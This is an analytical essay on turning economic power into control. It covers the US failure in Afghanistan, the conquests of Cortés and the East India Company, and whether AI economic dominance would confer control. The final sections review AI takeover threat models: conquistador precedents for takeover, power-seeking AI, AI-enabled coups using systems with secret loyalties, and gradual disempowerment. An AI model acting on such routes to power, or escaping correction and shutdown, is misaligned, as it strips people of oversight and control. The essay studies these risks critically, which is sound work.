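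The government also depended on foreign grants for most of its income. In 2020 it collected about 2.3 billion dollars and received 8.6 billion in grants. The revenue it collected was about 11 per cent of GDP, which is not especially low for so poor a country, so its score on a measure of relative political capacity might have looked normal. But the World Bank put security spending at about 28 per cent of GDP in 2019, more than twice what the government collected, so no plausible improvement in tax collection could have paid for the army the United States had designed.

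Part of that army existed only on payrolls. Officers invented soldiers and police, known as ghosts, and kept their salaries. SIGAR estimated that about $300 million a year went to police whose existence nobody could verify. On 14 August 2021, the day before Kabul fell, the payroll system listed 112,924 police, with 93.5 per cent recorded as present for duty, although the Taliban held most of the country.

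American officials repeatedly said Afghanistan had more than 300,000 soldiers and police. Jonathan Schroden, a security analyst, estimated in January 2021 that the army had about 96,000 trained fighters, against a Taliban core of about 60,000. Khalid Payenda, the last acting finance minister, said after the collapse that the army and police together had numbered 40,000 to 50,000 at best. His estimate is much lower than most others.

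| How the forces are counted | Government | Taliban | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official total against Biden's figure | 300,000 | 75,000 | 4 to 1 |
| Schroden's estimate of fighters | 96,000 | 60,000 | 1.6 to 1 |
| Middle of Payenda's range against Biden's figure | 45,000 | 75,000 | 0.6 to 1 |

Even outnumbering the Taliban 1.6 to 1 did not give the government a comfortable margin, because it had to guard cities, roads and hundreds of checkpoints while the Taliban chose where to attack. Schroden expected the Taliban to have a slight but growing military advantage once the Americans left.

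Afghan soldiers often did not stay in the army. In 2017 the US Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) reported that the army lost about a third of its members every year. At that rate only about 30 per cent of recruits would remain after three years, so much of the training budget went on replacing trained soldiers who had left.

### An army that needed Americans

The United States modelled the Afghan forces on its own, with close air support, helicopter evacuation of the wounded and computerised supply. These systems worked while Americans were there to run them. Afghan mechanics knew the Soviet-designed Mi-17 helicopter and could do most of its maintenance, and American advisers expected them to do all of it by 2019. But the United States began replacing the Mi-17 with the more complicated Black Hawk, partly because sanctions and politics made Russian spare parts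 hard to buy, and the expected date for self-sufficiency moved to 2030 at the earliest.

General Sami Sadat told SIGAR that 60 per cent of the Black Hawks stopped flying within months after the contractors left in 2021. The Taliban had cut many roads, so isolated bases depended on aircraft for ammunition, food and water. The Afghans also depended on foreign contractors to track supplies. The contractors had controlled the inventory system to prevent theft, so senior Afghan officials could not find out what was in their own warehouses.

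Advisers did too much themselves. John Nicholson, a retired American general, said that perhaps "the coaches became the players". The advisers' behavior was understandable, because they had to improve security before a political deadline and American troops were better at almost every task. Each time they took over a difficult operation, they made it more likely to succeed but gave Afghan officers less practice.

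Short tours made this worse. Advisers usually served for a year or less, often with little preparation, and left around the time they were getting to know their Afghan counterparts. National Guard units took over much of the Afghan army's training after 2003. During the surge the Pentagon changed its method of assessing Afghan units five times, so nobody could track their progress. Even units with the highest rating achieved, "independent with advisors", still relied on advisers. The figures could also hide very low standards. In 2005 the US military counted 34,000 "trained" police, but only 3,900 of them had taken the basic eight-week course.

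Ghani was also partly to blame. He changed commanders often, favoured loyalists and sidelined young officers whom the Americans had trained. This resembles the coup-proofing that Talmadge describes, although Ghani seems to have worried about political rivals at least as much as about a coup. He believed until very late that the United States would not leave, and according to SIGAR he did not realise how much his forces depended on American support. On 1 August 2021 he was still presenting a plan to improve security within six months.

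### Did aid buy support?

American planners assumed that Afghans who received roads, schools and jobs would support the government and stop helping the Taliban. Several researchers tested this assumption in the field.

Andrew Beath, Fotini Christia and Ruben Enikolopov studied the National Solidarity Programme, Afghanistan's largest development programme. Each village elected a council and received a grant of 200 dollars per household, up to 60,000 dollars, for projects such as wells or small power plants. The researchers chose 500 villages in ten districts, paired similar ones, and randomly picked one of each pair to enter the programme in 2007. The other villages had to wait and served as the comparison group.

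A 2012 study reported that Afghan villagers in an aid programme felt better off and thought more highly of the government. It also found weaker evidence that attacks had fallen. But these improvements did not appear in the study's two eastern districts near Pakistan, where violence was already high. Later surveys found that opinions of the government slipped back once the projects were finished. The study excluded the southern provinces where the war was worst, because researchers could not work there safely, so its average result probably overstates how useful aid was in the war as a whole.

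Renard Sexton's *Aid as a Tool against Insurgency* (2016) studied the American commanders' fund for local projects. It compared how violence changed after new spending in districts that pro-government forces already controlled and in districts they were contesting with the Taliban. Aid reduced violence only in the controlled districts, while insurgent attacks increased in the contested ones. Sexton argues that the Taliban had a reason to attack projects that might win people over, and were able to do so in contested districts. This was not a randomised experiment, and commanders may have spent money where they expected trouble, but the result fits what Beath and colleagues found in the east.

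In a third study, Jason Lyall, Yang-Yang Zhou and Kosuke Imai (2020) randomly offered 2,597 young people in Kandahar vocational training, a cash payment of 75 dollars, both or neither. Training alone raised incomes but hardly affected which side people supported. Cash alone increased support for the government at first, but the effect soon reversed and left the Taliban slightly more popular than before. Training and cash together increased support for the government for at least eight months. The researchers concluded that people were responding more to signs that the government was competent and would stay than to the money itself.

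These results suggest that the United States had the timing and location of its aid nearly backwards. Villages were most receptive where security was already good, as it was in much of the country in the first few years after 2001. Reconstruction spending peaked between 2009 and 2012, when the Taliban had returned, and much of it went to the contested south and east. Earlier spending might have worked better, but it would still have needed an honest government to maintain services, because the gains from the village programme faded without them.

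### Which explanation fits the evidence?

Many of the former officials and observers whom SIGAR interviewed for its last report concluded that the United States' aim may have been unachievable with any strategy or level of resources. The United States wanted Afghans to accept a new kind of government, which depended on their compliance, and in 2001 the country had very few of the institutions such a government needs. Several of the officials said they had doubted the project for years. They were speaking after the collapse, when it is easy to call failure inevitable, but the results of the surge support their conclusion. Even with 140,000 foreign troops and the largest aid budgets of the war, the Afghan government did not become self-sustaining.

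A less ambitious aim might have been achievable. When Soviet troops left in February 1989, most observers expected Mohammad Najibullah's government to fall within months. It held the main cities for three years against rebels who, like the Taliban later, had refuge in Pakistan, and it fell in 1992 after Moscow stopped sending money, fuel and weapons. The government was neither democratic nor popular, but its army could operate its own equipment, and its enemies were more divided than the Taliban were in 2021.

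People who blame poor execution can point to the Afghan special forces. American special operations troops trained these soldiers consistently over many years, and the Afghans they trained fought far better than the rest of the army. But there were too few of them to defend the whole country, and in 2021 commanders rushed them from one threatened place to another until they were exhausted.

Former officials and analysts disagree about whether more resources would have helped. David Barno, who commanded American forces from 2003 to 2005, thinks the war would have gone very differently without the war in Iraq. Kate Clark of the Afghanistan Analysts Network argues that the small American force of the early years was already doing harm, and Jacqueline Hazelton told SIGAR that more of the same effort would have made things worse. Clark and Hazelton are probably right about extra troops who would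 have gone on raids on behalf of men like Sherzai. Their argument applies less well to police trainers or village grants, which were scarce when they had the best chance of working.

Refuge in Pakistan helps explain how the Taliban survived both their defeat in 2001 and the surge. The Afghanistan War Commission's *Second Interim Report* (2025), which presents themes for study and not final judgments, describes Pakistan's unwillingness to deny the Taliban sanctuary as meaningfully helping the insurgency. The United States had trouble pressuring Pakistan because American supplies came through Pakistani territory. When Pakistan closed the roads for seven months in 2011 and 2012, using longer routes through Central Asia cost the United States about $100 million more a month. But sanctuary does not explain why the Afghan army gave up so many cities with little fighting, since the Afghan government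 had far more foreign help than the Taliban did.

Carter Malkasian, a historian who was a civilian adviser in Helmand and later advised the most senior American officer, puts more weight on what the two sides were fighting for. In *The American War in Afghanistan* (2021), he argues that the Taliban could present themselves as defenders of Islam against a foreign occupation, and that many people see resisting occupation as part of being Afghan. The government could not make the same claim because it depended on non-Muslim foreigners. As a result, Taliban fighters were more willing to kill and die. At Kunduz in 2015, by Malkasian's account, about 500 Taliban routed some 3,000 soldiers and police.

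Lyall, Graeme Blair and Imai (2013) surveyed 2,754 men in five provinces where most people are Pashtun, the Taliban's main ethnic group. Asking directly about the Taliban would have been dangerous and unreliable, so they asked about policies and told some of the men, chosen at random, that the Taliban or the foreign forces supported those policies. Men who said that foreign forces had harmed them or their community were more favourable to the Taliban, but men who said the Taliban had done so were hardly more favourable to the foreign forces. If people forgive harm from their own side but not from outsiders, a foreign army loses support even when it is more careful than its enemy.

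Malkasian's explanation does not easily account for when the resistance grew. Afghans were as Muslim and as attached to their independence in 2002 as in 2006, yet there was little resistance at first. Night raids, air strikes and abusive officials probably turned a general dislike of occupation into a willingness to fight. Belief also motivated some on the government side, since about 69,000 Afghan soldiers and police died in the war. Many fought hard for their own villages or units but saw no reason to die for Ghani. A former interior minister told SIGAR that nobody wanted to die for people who had come to rob the country.

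The terms of the withdrawal best explain why the end came so quickly. The Doha agreement removed most of the air strikes, then the contractors, and showed every Afghan commander which side the Americans expected to deal with in future. SIGAR found that soldiers' morale fell sharply. Each surrender then made others more likely, because a soldier who expected the next outpost to surrender risked dying for nothing if he fought, and the Taliban were offering amnesty and sometimes cash. An army can fall apart in days after a fairly small change in what its members expect of one another, so the speed of the collapse is weak evidence for the view, which one researcher put to SIGAR, that extra years of support would have made no difference.

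The Afghan government made its own position worse. Responsible Statecraft (2022), an online magazine, summarised another SIGAR study that listed six causes of the government's fall. Only one, the exclusion of Kabul from the talks with the Taliban, was mainly an American decision. The others included the government's disbelief that the United States would leave, its insistence that the Taliban join the existing republic, the Taliban's refusal to compromise, and Ghani's reliance on a small circle of loyalists.

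A small American force could probably have postponed the Afghan government's defeat for years, but there is little sign that it would have produced an Afghan army able to manage without it. Hugo Llorens, a former head of the American embassy, told SIGAR that a long-term presence was affordable, which is hard to dispute in terms of money and American lives. Fewer than 20 Americans a year died in combat between 2015 and 2019. But thousands of Afghan soldiers were dying each year and the Taliban were gaining ground, so the stalemate was not stable. Americans were also unusually safe after February 2020 because the Taliban had agreed not to attack them, and the Taliban threatened to resume attacks if the troops stayed past May 2021.

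### The aim against al-Qaeda

The United States largely achieved its original, narrower aim against al-Qaeda. American forces killed bin Laden in Pakistan in May 2011, and al-Qaeda never carried out another attack on the scale of 11 September. The Afghanistan War Commission notes that ten years of operations had significantly degraded the group's leadership and infrastructure. Killing or capturing its members did not require Afghan villagers to accept a government in Kabul.

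It is hard to say how much of this success came from the war in Afghanistan, because airport security, intelligence work and drone strikes in Pakistan also made attacks harder. In July 2022, eleven months after the withdrawal, an American drone killed bin Laden's successor, Ayman al-Zawahiri, at a house in central Kabul. Zawahiri evidently felt safe under the Taliban, which casts doubt on their promises at Doha, but the strike showed that the United States could still reach al-Qaeda's leaders without troops in the country.

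The Commission is now asking why the United States invested so much in the Afghan state if remote operations could protect Americans. Officials at the time believed that al-Qaeda would return unless a friendly government controlled the territory. That belief kept the war going for ten years after bin Laden's death, and roughly a third of American military deaths in Afghanistan occurred in those years.

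## How have small forces gained control far beyond their resources?

The United States could not turn a thousandfold economic advantage into lasting control of Afghanistan. Yet a few hundred Spaniards took central Mexico between 1519 and 1521, and an English trading company took Bengal between 1757 and 1765. Both began with far fewer people and far less money than their opponents, and both won with armies made up mostly of local soldiers.

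### Cortés in Mexico

Hernán Cortés landed in April 1519 with about 500 soldiers, 100 sailors and 14 small cannon. The Aztec empire had several million people, and over 200,000 of them lived in its island capital, Tenochtitlan. The empire was a network of cities that kept their own rulers and paid tribute to the capital, often resentfully. Tlaxcala, an independent state surrounded by Aztec tributaries, first fought Cortés and then joined him.

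In November Cortés entered Tenochtitlan as a guest, and within a week he took the emperor, Moctezuma, hostage. Cortés gave orders through him for about six months. But an Aztec ruler had to look strong to keep his position, so every order Moctezuma passed on weakened the authority Cortés relied on.

Cortés left the city in May 1520 to fight a larger Spanish force that the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest him. He attacked at night, captured its commander, Pánfilo de Narváez, and won over most of the men with promises of gold. Meanwhile his deputy massacred Aztec nobles at a festival, and the city rose in revolt. The Spaniards fled on the night of 30 June. By the time they reached Tlaxcala they had lost over 860 men, more than Cortés had originally landed with.

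The Tlaxcalans could have destroyed the weakened Spanish force, and Aztec envoys offered peace if they did. The Tlaxcalans renewed their alliance with the Spaniards instead, but demanded the city of Cholula, an equal share of the spoils and freedom from tribute. Cortés then attacked the weaker Aztec tributaries one at a time, and more cities changed sides as it became safer to do so. In May 1521 he besieged Tenochtitlan with about 900 Spaniards, 13 small warships built for the lake, and between 50,000 and 200,000 indigenous allies. Spaniards made up at most 2 per cent of this army. The city surrendered on 13 August.

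Horses, steel and ships made the Spaniards very hard to beat in the open. A week after fleeing Tenochtitlan, they defeated a much larger army at Otumba, where a few horsemen charged its commander and killed him. On the lake, their ships stopped the canoes that brought food to the city. These advantages helped less in the streets. During the siege the Aztecs captured some 65 Spaniards in one day and nearly took Cortés. According to one of his soldiers, all but about 200 of the 24,000 allies in the Spanish camps then went home. The Spaniards held their positions for twelve days before the allies began to return, but they could hardly have taken the city alone.

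Smallpox arrived with Narváez's expedition and reached Tenochtitlan in the autumn of 1520. *Emergence of epidemic diseases*, a medical review, calls the disease the pivotal factor in the conquest, while the historian Francis Brooks thought the outbreak was as mild as those in Europe. McCaa (1994), in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*, checked Brooks's sources against many others in Spanish and Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language. He concluded that the death rate was several times Europe's but below 50 percent. The dead included Cuitlahuac, the emperor who had driven the Spaniards out and had ruled for only eighty days.

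Smallpox killed Cortés's allies too, including the Tlaxcalan leader who had argued most strongly for supporting him, but its political effects favored Cortés. New Aztec emperors normally raided subject towns to enforce their loyalty, and Cuitlahuac's young successor had no chance to do this. Cortés, meanwhile, chose replacements for some of the rulers who had died. A military history that McCaa quotes calls the victory "more political than military". Smallpox probably made the siege much easier, but it does not explain how Cortés survived his first year or why Tlaxcala took him back.

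Cortés was also very lucky with reinforcements. About 1,800 Spaniards died during the campaign, three times the number who had landed with him. Most of their replacements came from the force sent to arrest him or from ships that the governor of Jamaica kept sending to a colony that no longer existed.

### The East India Company in Bengal

Bengal was one of the richest provinces of the Mughal empire, and by the 1750s its ruler, the nawab, was almost independent. The East India Company traded there from Calcutta. In 1756 a new nawab, Siraj ud-Daula, captured Calcutta after the Company strengthened the town's defences without his permission. Robert Clive retook it in January 1757 with troops from Madras, where the Company had been preparing to fight the French.

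Siraj had quarrelled with several of his generals and with the Jagat Seths, the bankers who financed his government. They agreed with Clive to replace Siraj with one of the generals, Mir Jafar. At Plassey, on 23 June, Clive had about 3,000 men, two-thirds of them Indian, against roughly 50,000. Commanders who had joined the plot led most of Siraj's army, and they kept their troops out of the fighting. A rainstorm soaked Siraj's gunpowder, but the Company's gunners had covered theirs. Clive lost about 20 dead and 50 wounded.

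Plassey was closer to a palace coup than to a victory over 50,000 men. Siraj had also sent some of his troops west because he feared an Afghan invasion. Even so, two days before the battle Clive voted with most of his officers to halt, and then changed his mind.

Mir Jafar became nawab and promised about £2.5 million in payments, and Clive personally received £234,000. Mir Jafar could not keep up with the payments. In 1760 the Company replaced him with Mir Qasim, who gave it the revenue of three districts to pay for its troops. Mir Qasim trained an army on European lines, and in 1763 he went to war with the Company, whose traders refused to pay his duties.

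A harder battle followed at Buxar in October 1764. About 7,000 Company soldiers, fewer than 900 of them European, beat an army of around 40,000 that the neighbouring state of Awadh had raised in alliance with Mir Qasim and the Mughal emperor. The Company had more than 800 killed and wounded. Weeks earlier some of its Indian soldiers had mutinied, and their commander had executed about two dozen of them.

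In 1765 the defeated emperor granted the Company the *diwani*, the right to collect revenue in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces, which had at least 20 million people. Clive sent London this estimate for the following year:

| | Million rupees |
|---|---|
| Expected revenue | 25.0 |
| Civil and military costs | −6.0 |
| Allowance for the nawab | −4.2 |
| Tribute to the emperor | −2.6 |
| Left for the Company | 12.2 |

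The Company forecast a surplus of about 1.65 million pounds, twice what it expected to spend on its administration and army in Bengal. The forecast proved too optimistic, but Indian taxes could now pay for Indian soldiers to conquer more of India. Bengal's revenue supported the Company's wars in the south and west. Some Indian rulers also agreed to pay for Company troops on their territory, and had to give up land when they fell behind. Awadh lost about half its territory this way in 1801. The number of Indian soldiers in the Company's armies rose from about 18,000 in 1763 to 115,000 in 1782 and 155,000 in 1805. This growth, roughly 5 per cent a year, took four decades, so the conquest of India was much slower than the conquest of Mexico.

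The East India Company came close to failing at least twice. In 1770 a famine killed a large part of Bengal's population, and the Company kept collecting taxes. By 1772 it could not pay its debts and had to borrow 1.4 million pounds from the British government, which began to regulate it in return. In 1779 the Marathas, a confederacy that controlled much of western and central India, forced a Company army to surrender at Wadgaon. The next year the southern state of Mysore destroyed a force of nearly 4,000 at Pollilur. The governor-general, Warren Hastings, sent men and money from Bengal and made a separate peace with the Marathas in 1782. If the Marathas and Mysore had kept fighting together, the Company might well have lost the south.

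Disease worked against the East India Company, killing Europeans in India faster than battle did. The Company's drilled infantry and quick-firing field guns gave it an advantage at Buxar, but Indian rulers soon hired European officers and copied its methods and weapons. Regular pay gave the Company a longer-lasting advantage by attracting soldiers who might have served its rivals, and its steady revenue persuaded Indian bankers to lend to it.

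### Kokotajlo's precedents for AI

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) argues that the three men's conquests make it more plausible that an AI with modest advantages could take over the world. He is answering people who think an AI would first need more power than everyone else combined.

Besides Cortés, Kokotajlo discusses Francisco Pizarro, who attacked the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand men. He concludes that a small force can sometimes conquer a large region quickly, even if it knows little about the region and its members are fighting among themselves. It needs somewhat better technology and more strategic and diplomatic cunning. He thinks the cunning came mostly from experience. For example, Pizarro knew how Cortés had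 captured an emperor and did the same, while the Incas had never heard of that capture.

Kokotajlo imagines an AI version of this, in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them and the advisers gradually become the real rulers. The AI would not need exotic weapons, since better software for drones, missile defence, cyberattacks, intelligence and propaganda might be enough. Kokotajlo's later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, describes military takeover as a diplomatic process in which people obey the claimant they expect others to obey, and each victory brings in allies for the next fight.

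Kokotajlo's account of growing alliances fits Mexico well. It also fits Bengal, which is not among his three cases. His description of the conquerors' advantages as modest is more doubtful. The Aztecs had no steel, horses or cannon, and critics pointed out that these made an enormous difference. He replied that he meant the gap would have looked small on paper, and that people may likewise underestimate what slightly better weapons could do for an AI.

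Most of the criticism was about disease. Matthew Barnett argued that epidemics had wrecked American societies and were the main reason they fell. Kokotajlo responded by limiting his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew the limit after reading three histories. He reasoned that even if disease had cut the Aztecs' strength by 90 per cent, they would still have vastly outnumbered the Spaniards.

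Much of Mexico's population collapse came after Tenochtitlan fell in 1521. *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* (Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues, 2002) puts deaths in the first smallpox epidemic at 5 to 8 million, and deaths in the epidemics that began in 1545 and 1576 at another 7 to 17 million. A population loss of 90 per cent is therefore far too high an estimate for 1521. The later deaths help explain why Spanish rule lasted, but not why the city fell.

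An epidemic can do damage out of proportion to the number of people it kills. In Peru, one killed the emperor and his heir, and Pizarro exploited the civil war that followed between two of the emperor's other sons. After his reading, Kokotajlo thought Cortés would have had more than a 10 per cent chance of winning without disease, and possibly more than 50 per cent. His argument largely holds if the chance was 50 per cent, but if it was only 10 per cent, Cortés would usually have lost without smallpox, which would make the disease decisive.

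Albuquerque's conquests are Kokotajlo's best answer to the objection about disease, because no plague helped him. But his goal was much easier, because he wanted ports, which ships could attack and resupply, and did not try to govern the tens of millions of people inland. He also failed to take Aden in 1513, so the Red Sea stayed open to his rivals' trade.

### Did Europeans have better armies?

In *Empires of the Weak* (2019), the political scientist J. C. Sharman argues that Europeans had no general military superiority over Asians and Africans before the late eighteenth century. As Hare explains in a review of the book, Sharman disputes the theory that constant war at home had given Europeans better armies and technology. Gennaioli and Voth used this "Military Revolution" to explain why money began to decide European battles, but Sharman doubts that it explains European expansion overseas.

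Arab News' *What We Are Reading Today* summarises Sharman's three explanations for European expansion: Europeans deferred to strong Asian and African rulers, disease helped them in the Americas, and they controlled the sea largely because most land powers did not care to compete for it. In Africa, according to New York Journal of Books' *Empires of the Weak*, Europeans kept mainly to small posts where they bought slaves from local chiefs. The Ottomans, Mughals and Chinese meanwhile built land empires that lasted for centuries.

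Several European defeats support him. In 1521, the year Tenochtitlan fell, a Chinese fleet drove Portuguese ships away from the coast near Canton. The Portuguese later got a base at Macau with Chinese permission and paid rent. The East India Company attacked the Mughal empire in 1686, lost, and had to ask the emperor for pardon and pay a fine. It stayed in India for the next seventy years because Indian rulers found its trade useful.

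Bengal is a harder case for Sharman because the East India Company won a real battle at Buxar against a much larger army. But nearly nine in ten of the Company's soldiers there were Indian, so the victory is better evidence of the value of an organisation that could pay and drill local troops than of European superiority. By the Opium Wars, Britain was clearly stronger militarily than China.

Kokotajlo says that if the conquerors had no advantage in cunning, his conclusion is even stronger, since they won with less. That is true of the claim that small forces can win. But if Sharman is right and the conquerors won mainly because of disease and local quarrels, the conquests are weaker evidence that an AI could win by being somewhat cleverer. Sharman's cases also suggest that small forces rarely took over a strong and united state. The Mughal empire in 1686 and China in 1521 were both strong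 and united enough to defeat such forces.

### The expeditions that failed

Mexico and Peru are famous because the Spaniards won there. Other expeditions with similar weapons went to North America in the same decades and achieved very little:

| Leader and date | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Juan Ponce de León, 1521 | About 200 | Local warriors drove them out of Florida and fatally wounded him |
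| Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón, 1526 | About 600 | He died within months, and about 150 returned |
| Pánfilo de Narváez, 1528 | About 300 went inland | Four survived |
| Hernando de Soto, 1539–43 | About 600 | About half survived, and they founded no colony |

When a listener at Kokotajlo's talk asked about failed conquistadors, Kokotajlo answered that perhaps six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved, and that there were no other empires like the Aztecs' and Incas' to conquer. This is a reasonable reply, since parties that never found an empire don't show that small forces fail to conquer them. But De Soto, who had been one of Pizarro's captains in Peru, gained nothing lasting in North America, even though he had horses, steel and as much experience of conquest as almost anyone alive.

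The Aztecs and Incas had already built systems of tribute and labour, which the Spaniards could take over and run through local lords. In Bengal, the East India Company likewise took over a working tax system, along with many of its Indian officials. Where power was more scattered, there was no capital whose capture would deliver the rest of the country, and conquest took much longer. The last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697, and the Mapuche of southern Chile kept their independence until the nineteenth century.

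The successful conquerors also had more resources by the decisive battle than their starting numbers suggest. Estimates of the Aztec army in 1521 run from 80,000 to 300,000, and Cortés's army may have been about as large. State backing partly explains how a few hundred outsiders came to lead such a coalition and then kept most of the gains. Spain sent more people and later disowned the treaty with Tlaxcala, and Britain rescued the East India Company from its debts. Kokotajlo notes that few reinforcements came from home during the fighting, but grants that claiming to represent a powerful king may have won Cortés and Pizarro their first audiences. Neither Cortés nor the Company kept final control. The Spanish crown soon sent its own officials to govern Mexico, and the British government took over India in 1858.

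Studying only the famous successes makes takeover look more common than it was, and it gives too much credit to boldness, cunning and better weapons, which many of the failed expeditions also had. The successes still matter, because even a one-in-ten chance of a small expedition taking over an empire would be far higher than a comparison of resources would suggest.

The same methods could bring quick success that did not last. In 1855 the American adventurer William Walker landed in Nicaragua with fewer than 60 men, invited by one side in a civil war. He captured the other side's capital within months and made himself president in 1856. Neighbouring Central American states then joined forces against him, and in May 1857 he surrendered to an American naval officer and left.

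## Would economic dominance by AI give it control?

AI would dominate the economy if AI systems produced or managed most of its output. That alone would not give AI control, because an economy is only latent power. Someone would still have to turn it into forces or other means of pressure, and then use those to change what people do. The United States failed to do this in Afghanistan, even though its economy was a thousand times larger than Afghanistan's.

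The claim also changes with who is supposed to gain control, and over whom:

| Who gains control | Over whom | What control would mean |
|---|---|---|
| A country that leads in AI | Other countries | They cannot refuse its terms |
| A company or small group that owns the best AI | Its own country | It decides policy and nobody can remove it |
| AI systems with aims of their own | People in general | People cannot correct them or switch them off |
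| Nobody in particular | People in general | Governments and firms stop responding to what people want |

A fund manager may invest billions without owning the money, and can still lose the job tomorrow. Likewise, if AI systems managed 80 per cent of output, we could not tell from that figure alone whether their owners could still overrule them.

### Routes from wealth to control

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for "complete world domination". *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the idea, points out that the size of the lead needed depends on the opposition, and that dominating people may be much harder than threatening to destroy them. The American economy is roughly a thousand times the size of North Korea's, and the United States could destroy the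 country in an afternoon, but it hasn't been able to make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons.

A strong side may also choose not to use its power. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not try to conquer the world. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's view that many reasons for such restraint would not apply to an AI. Most people, for example, would refuse to bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, but an AI might accept. If Bostrom is right, an AI would be less likely to hold back from using an advantage, but it would have to gain one first.

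In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joe Carlsmith (2022) thinks the human position would be "tenuous" if nearly all the most capable AI systems sought power in unintended ways and also drove most scientific, technological and economic growth. He does not assume that a single AI would dominate. The systems might compete with one another, as countries do now, while people had as little say as chimpanzees have today. But he calls the move from seeking power to getting it "non-trivial". An AI that outperforms the best individual workers may not outperform the best organisations, and its opponents would have AI too. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates his argument as separate premises, so a reader can accept that some AI systems will seek power but doubt, perhaps because of conversion losses, that they will disempower humanity.

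A country might also come to dominate without fighting anyone. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), the researcher Tom Davidson starts from the fact that two economies growing at the same steady rate keep the same relative size. He argues that this could change once AI does both mental and physical work, because a country could then use its output to build more workers, which would produce more output. In his simplest model, a larger economy grows faster:

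Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. Suppose k is 0.01, country A starts with an output of 2 and country B starts with 1. After 40 years A produces 10 and B about 1.7. After 49 years A produces 100 and B about 2. After 50 years the formula gives A infinite output, so it can only describe a phase of growth that some limit ends.

Davidson considers several objections to the idea that a country leading in AI could outgrow the rest of the world. If the other countries trade with each other, they grow as one large economy, so a single country could outgrow them only if it started with more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter, though he thinks a lead in AI could raise that to about 70 per cent. No country can make advanced chips alone, but a leader might accept a temporary loss of output to become self-sufficient.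 The objection he takes most seriously is that other countries would copy the leader's technology. He tentatively concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading.

He deliberately leaves out whether other countries would use force to prevent this. The omission matters a great deal, because a country that expected to become irrelevant would have a strong reason to attack data centres while it still could. Its nuclear weapons would also work even if its share of world output had fallen to 1 per cent.

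Davidson also wrote a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, which he discusses in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). In the past, anyone who wanted to seize a country needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep working. If AI systems did those jobs, a head of state or a company's leaders could seize power with far fewer willing people. The report covers AI systems that obey one person, systems with secret loyalties, and small groups with sole access to the most capable models. Such a group would need to control the machines that did the army's and the government's work, but would not need to dominate the whole economy.

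Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control even if no AI system tried to take it. Governments look after their citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes, serve in the army and obey the law without constant coercion. If taxes on AI profits replaced taxes on wages, and machines replaced soldiers and officials, governments would have less reason to listen to citizens. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI systems to draft laws, explain them and carry them out. In the milder version, people stay rich but lose influence. In the worst version, they cannot afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

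Kulveit and colleagues compare this to oil states, whose rulers depend less on taxpayers. The comparison supports part of their argument, but Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Income that does not come from citizens seems to be more dangerous where institutions are already weak. But Norway's police, judges and soldiers are still Norwegians, so its example does not show what would happen if machines replaced them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, for leaving out the social mechanisms needed to produce the result. This criticism is fair for the final stages, where it is hard to see why voters who could still remove a government would let it abandon them.

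### Would the lead spread to others?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, expect AI to change society slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* they describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, without needing drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They separate three stages, which a review in Jotwell illustrates with legal work. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when many law firms adopt the tool. Narayanan warns in a set of slides against inferring one stage from another. Passing the bar exam does not show that an AI can do a lawyer's job, because the job does not consist of answering exam questions.

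The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a related argument about countries in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He finds that the countries that gained most from past industrial revolutions were those that spread broadly useful technologies through their whole economies. They did not always lead in the most exciting new industry. Germany was ahead in chemicals before 1914, for example, but the United States trained far more ordinary engineers who could use machine tools across manufacturing. On this view, the country with the best AI models might not have the most economic growth.

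These arguments are good reasons to doubt that dominance will come quickly or belong to one country, but they don't settle what dominance would lead to. If AI systems produced most of the world's output, diffusion would, by definition, already have happened. Still, slow diffusion gives governments time to write rules and people time to learn which systems they can trust, and wide diffusion would give the leader's opponents AI of their own.

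Technology could also spread more slowly once AI does the research. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that companies leak secrets because thousands of people know them, and that spies would have nobody to recruit at an AI laboratory with no human researchers. In Davidson's own scenario, however, American AI systems would earn the most by directing production in places like Germany, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. The new robots would then be on German soil, where the German government could tax, copy or seize them.

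### Owning and taxing

Governments could find an AI economy unusually easy to tax because, like the mines in Organski and Kugler's equation, it might belong to a handful of large firms. These firms could move profits abroad, as technology companies already do, but they could not easily hide their enormous data centres. States would probably collect a larger share of the economy as revenue.

A company is in a weaker position because its wealth consists largely of legal claims that a government enforces. The Russian oil company Yukos and the Chinese payments company Ant Group could not use their money to protect themselves from their governments. Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia when the government arrested him in 2003 and then broke up Yukos, his company. In November 2020, Chinese regulators stopped Ant Group's stock market listing two days before its shares were due to start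 trading.

AI companies have begun to test these limits. In February 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, moved to label Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain after the company refused to let the armed forces use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the models but gave the military six months to phase them out, which suggests that it already relied on them. Anthropic had enough leverage to refuse the government's demand, but it sought protection by suing in that government's courts.

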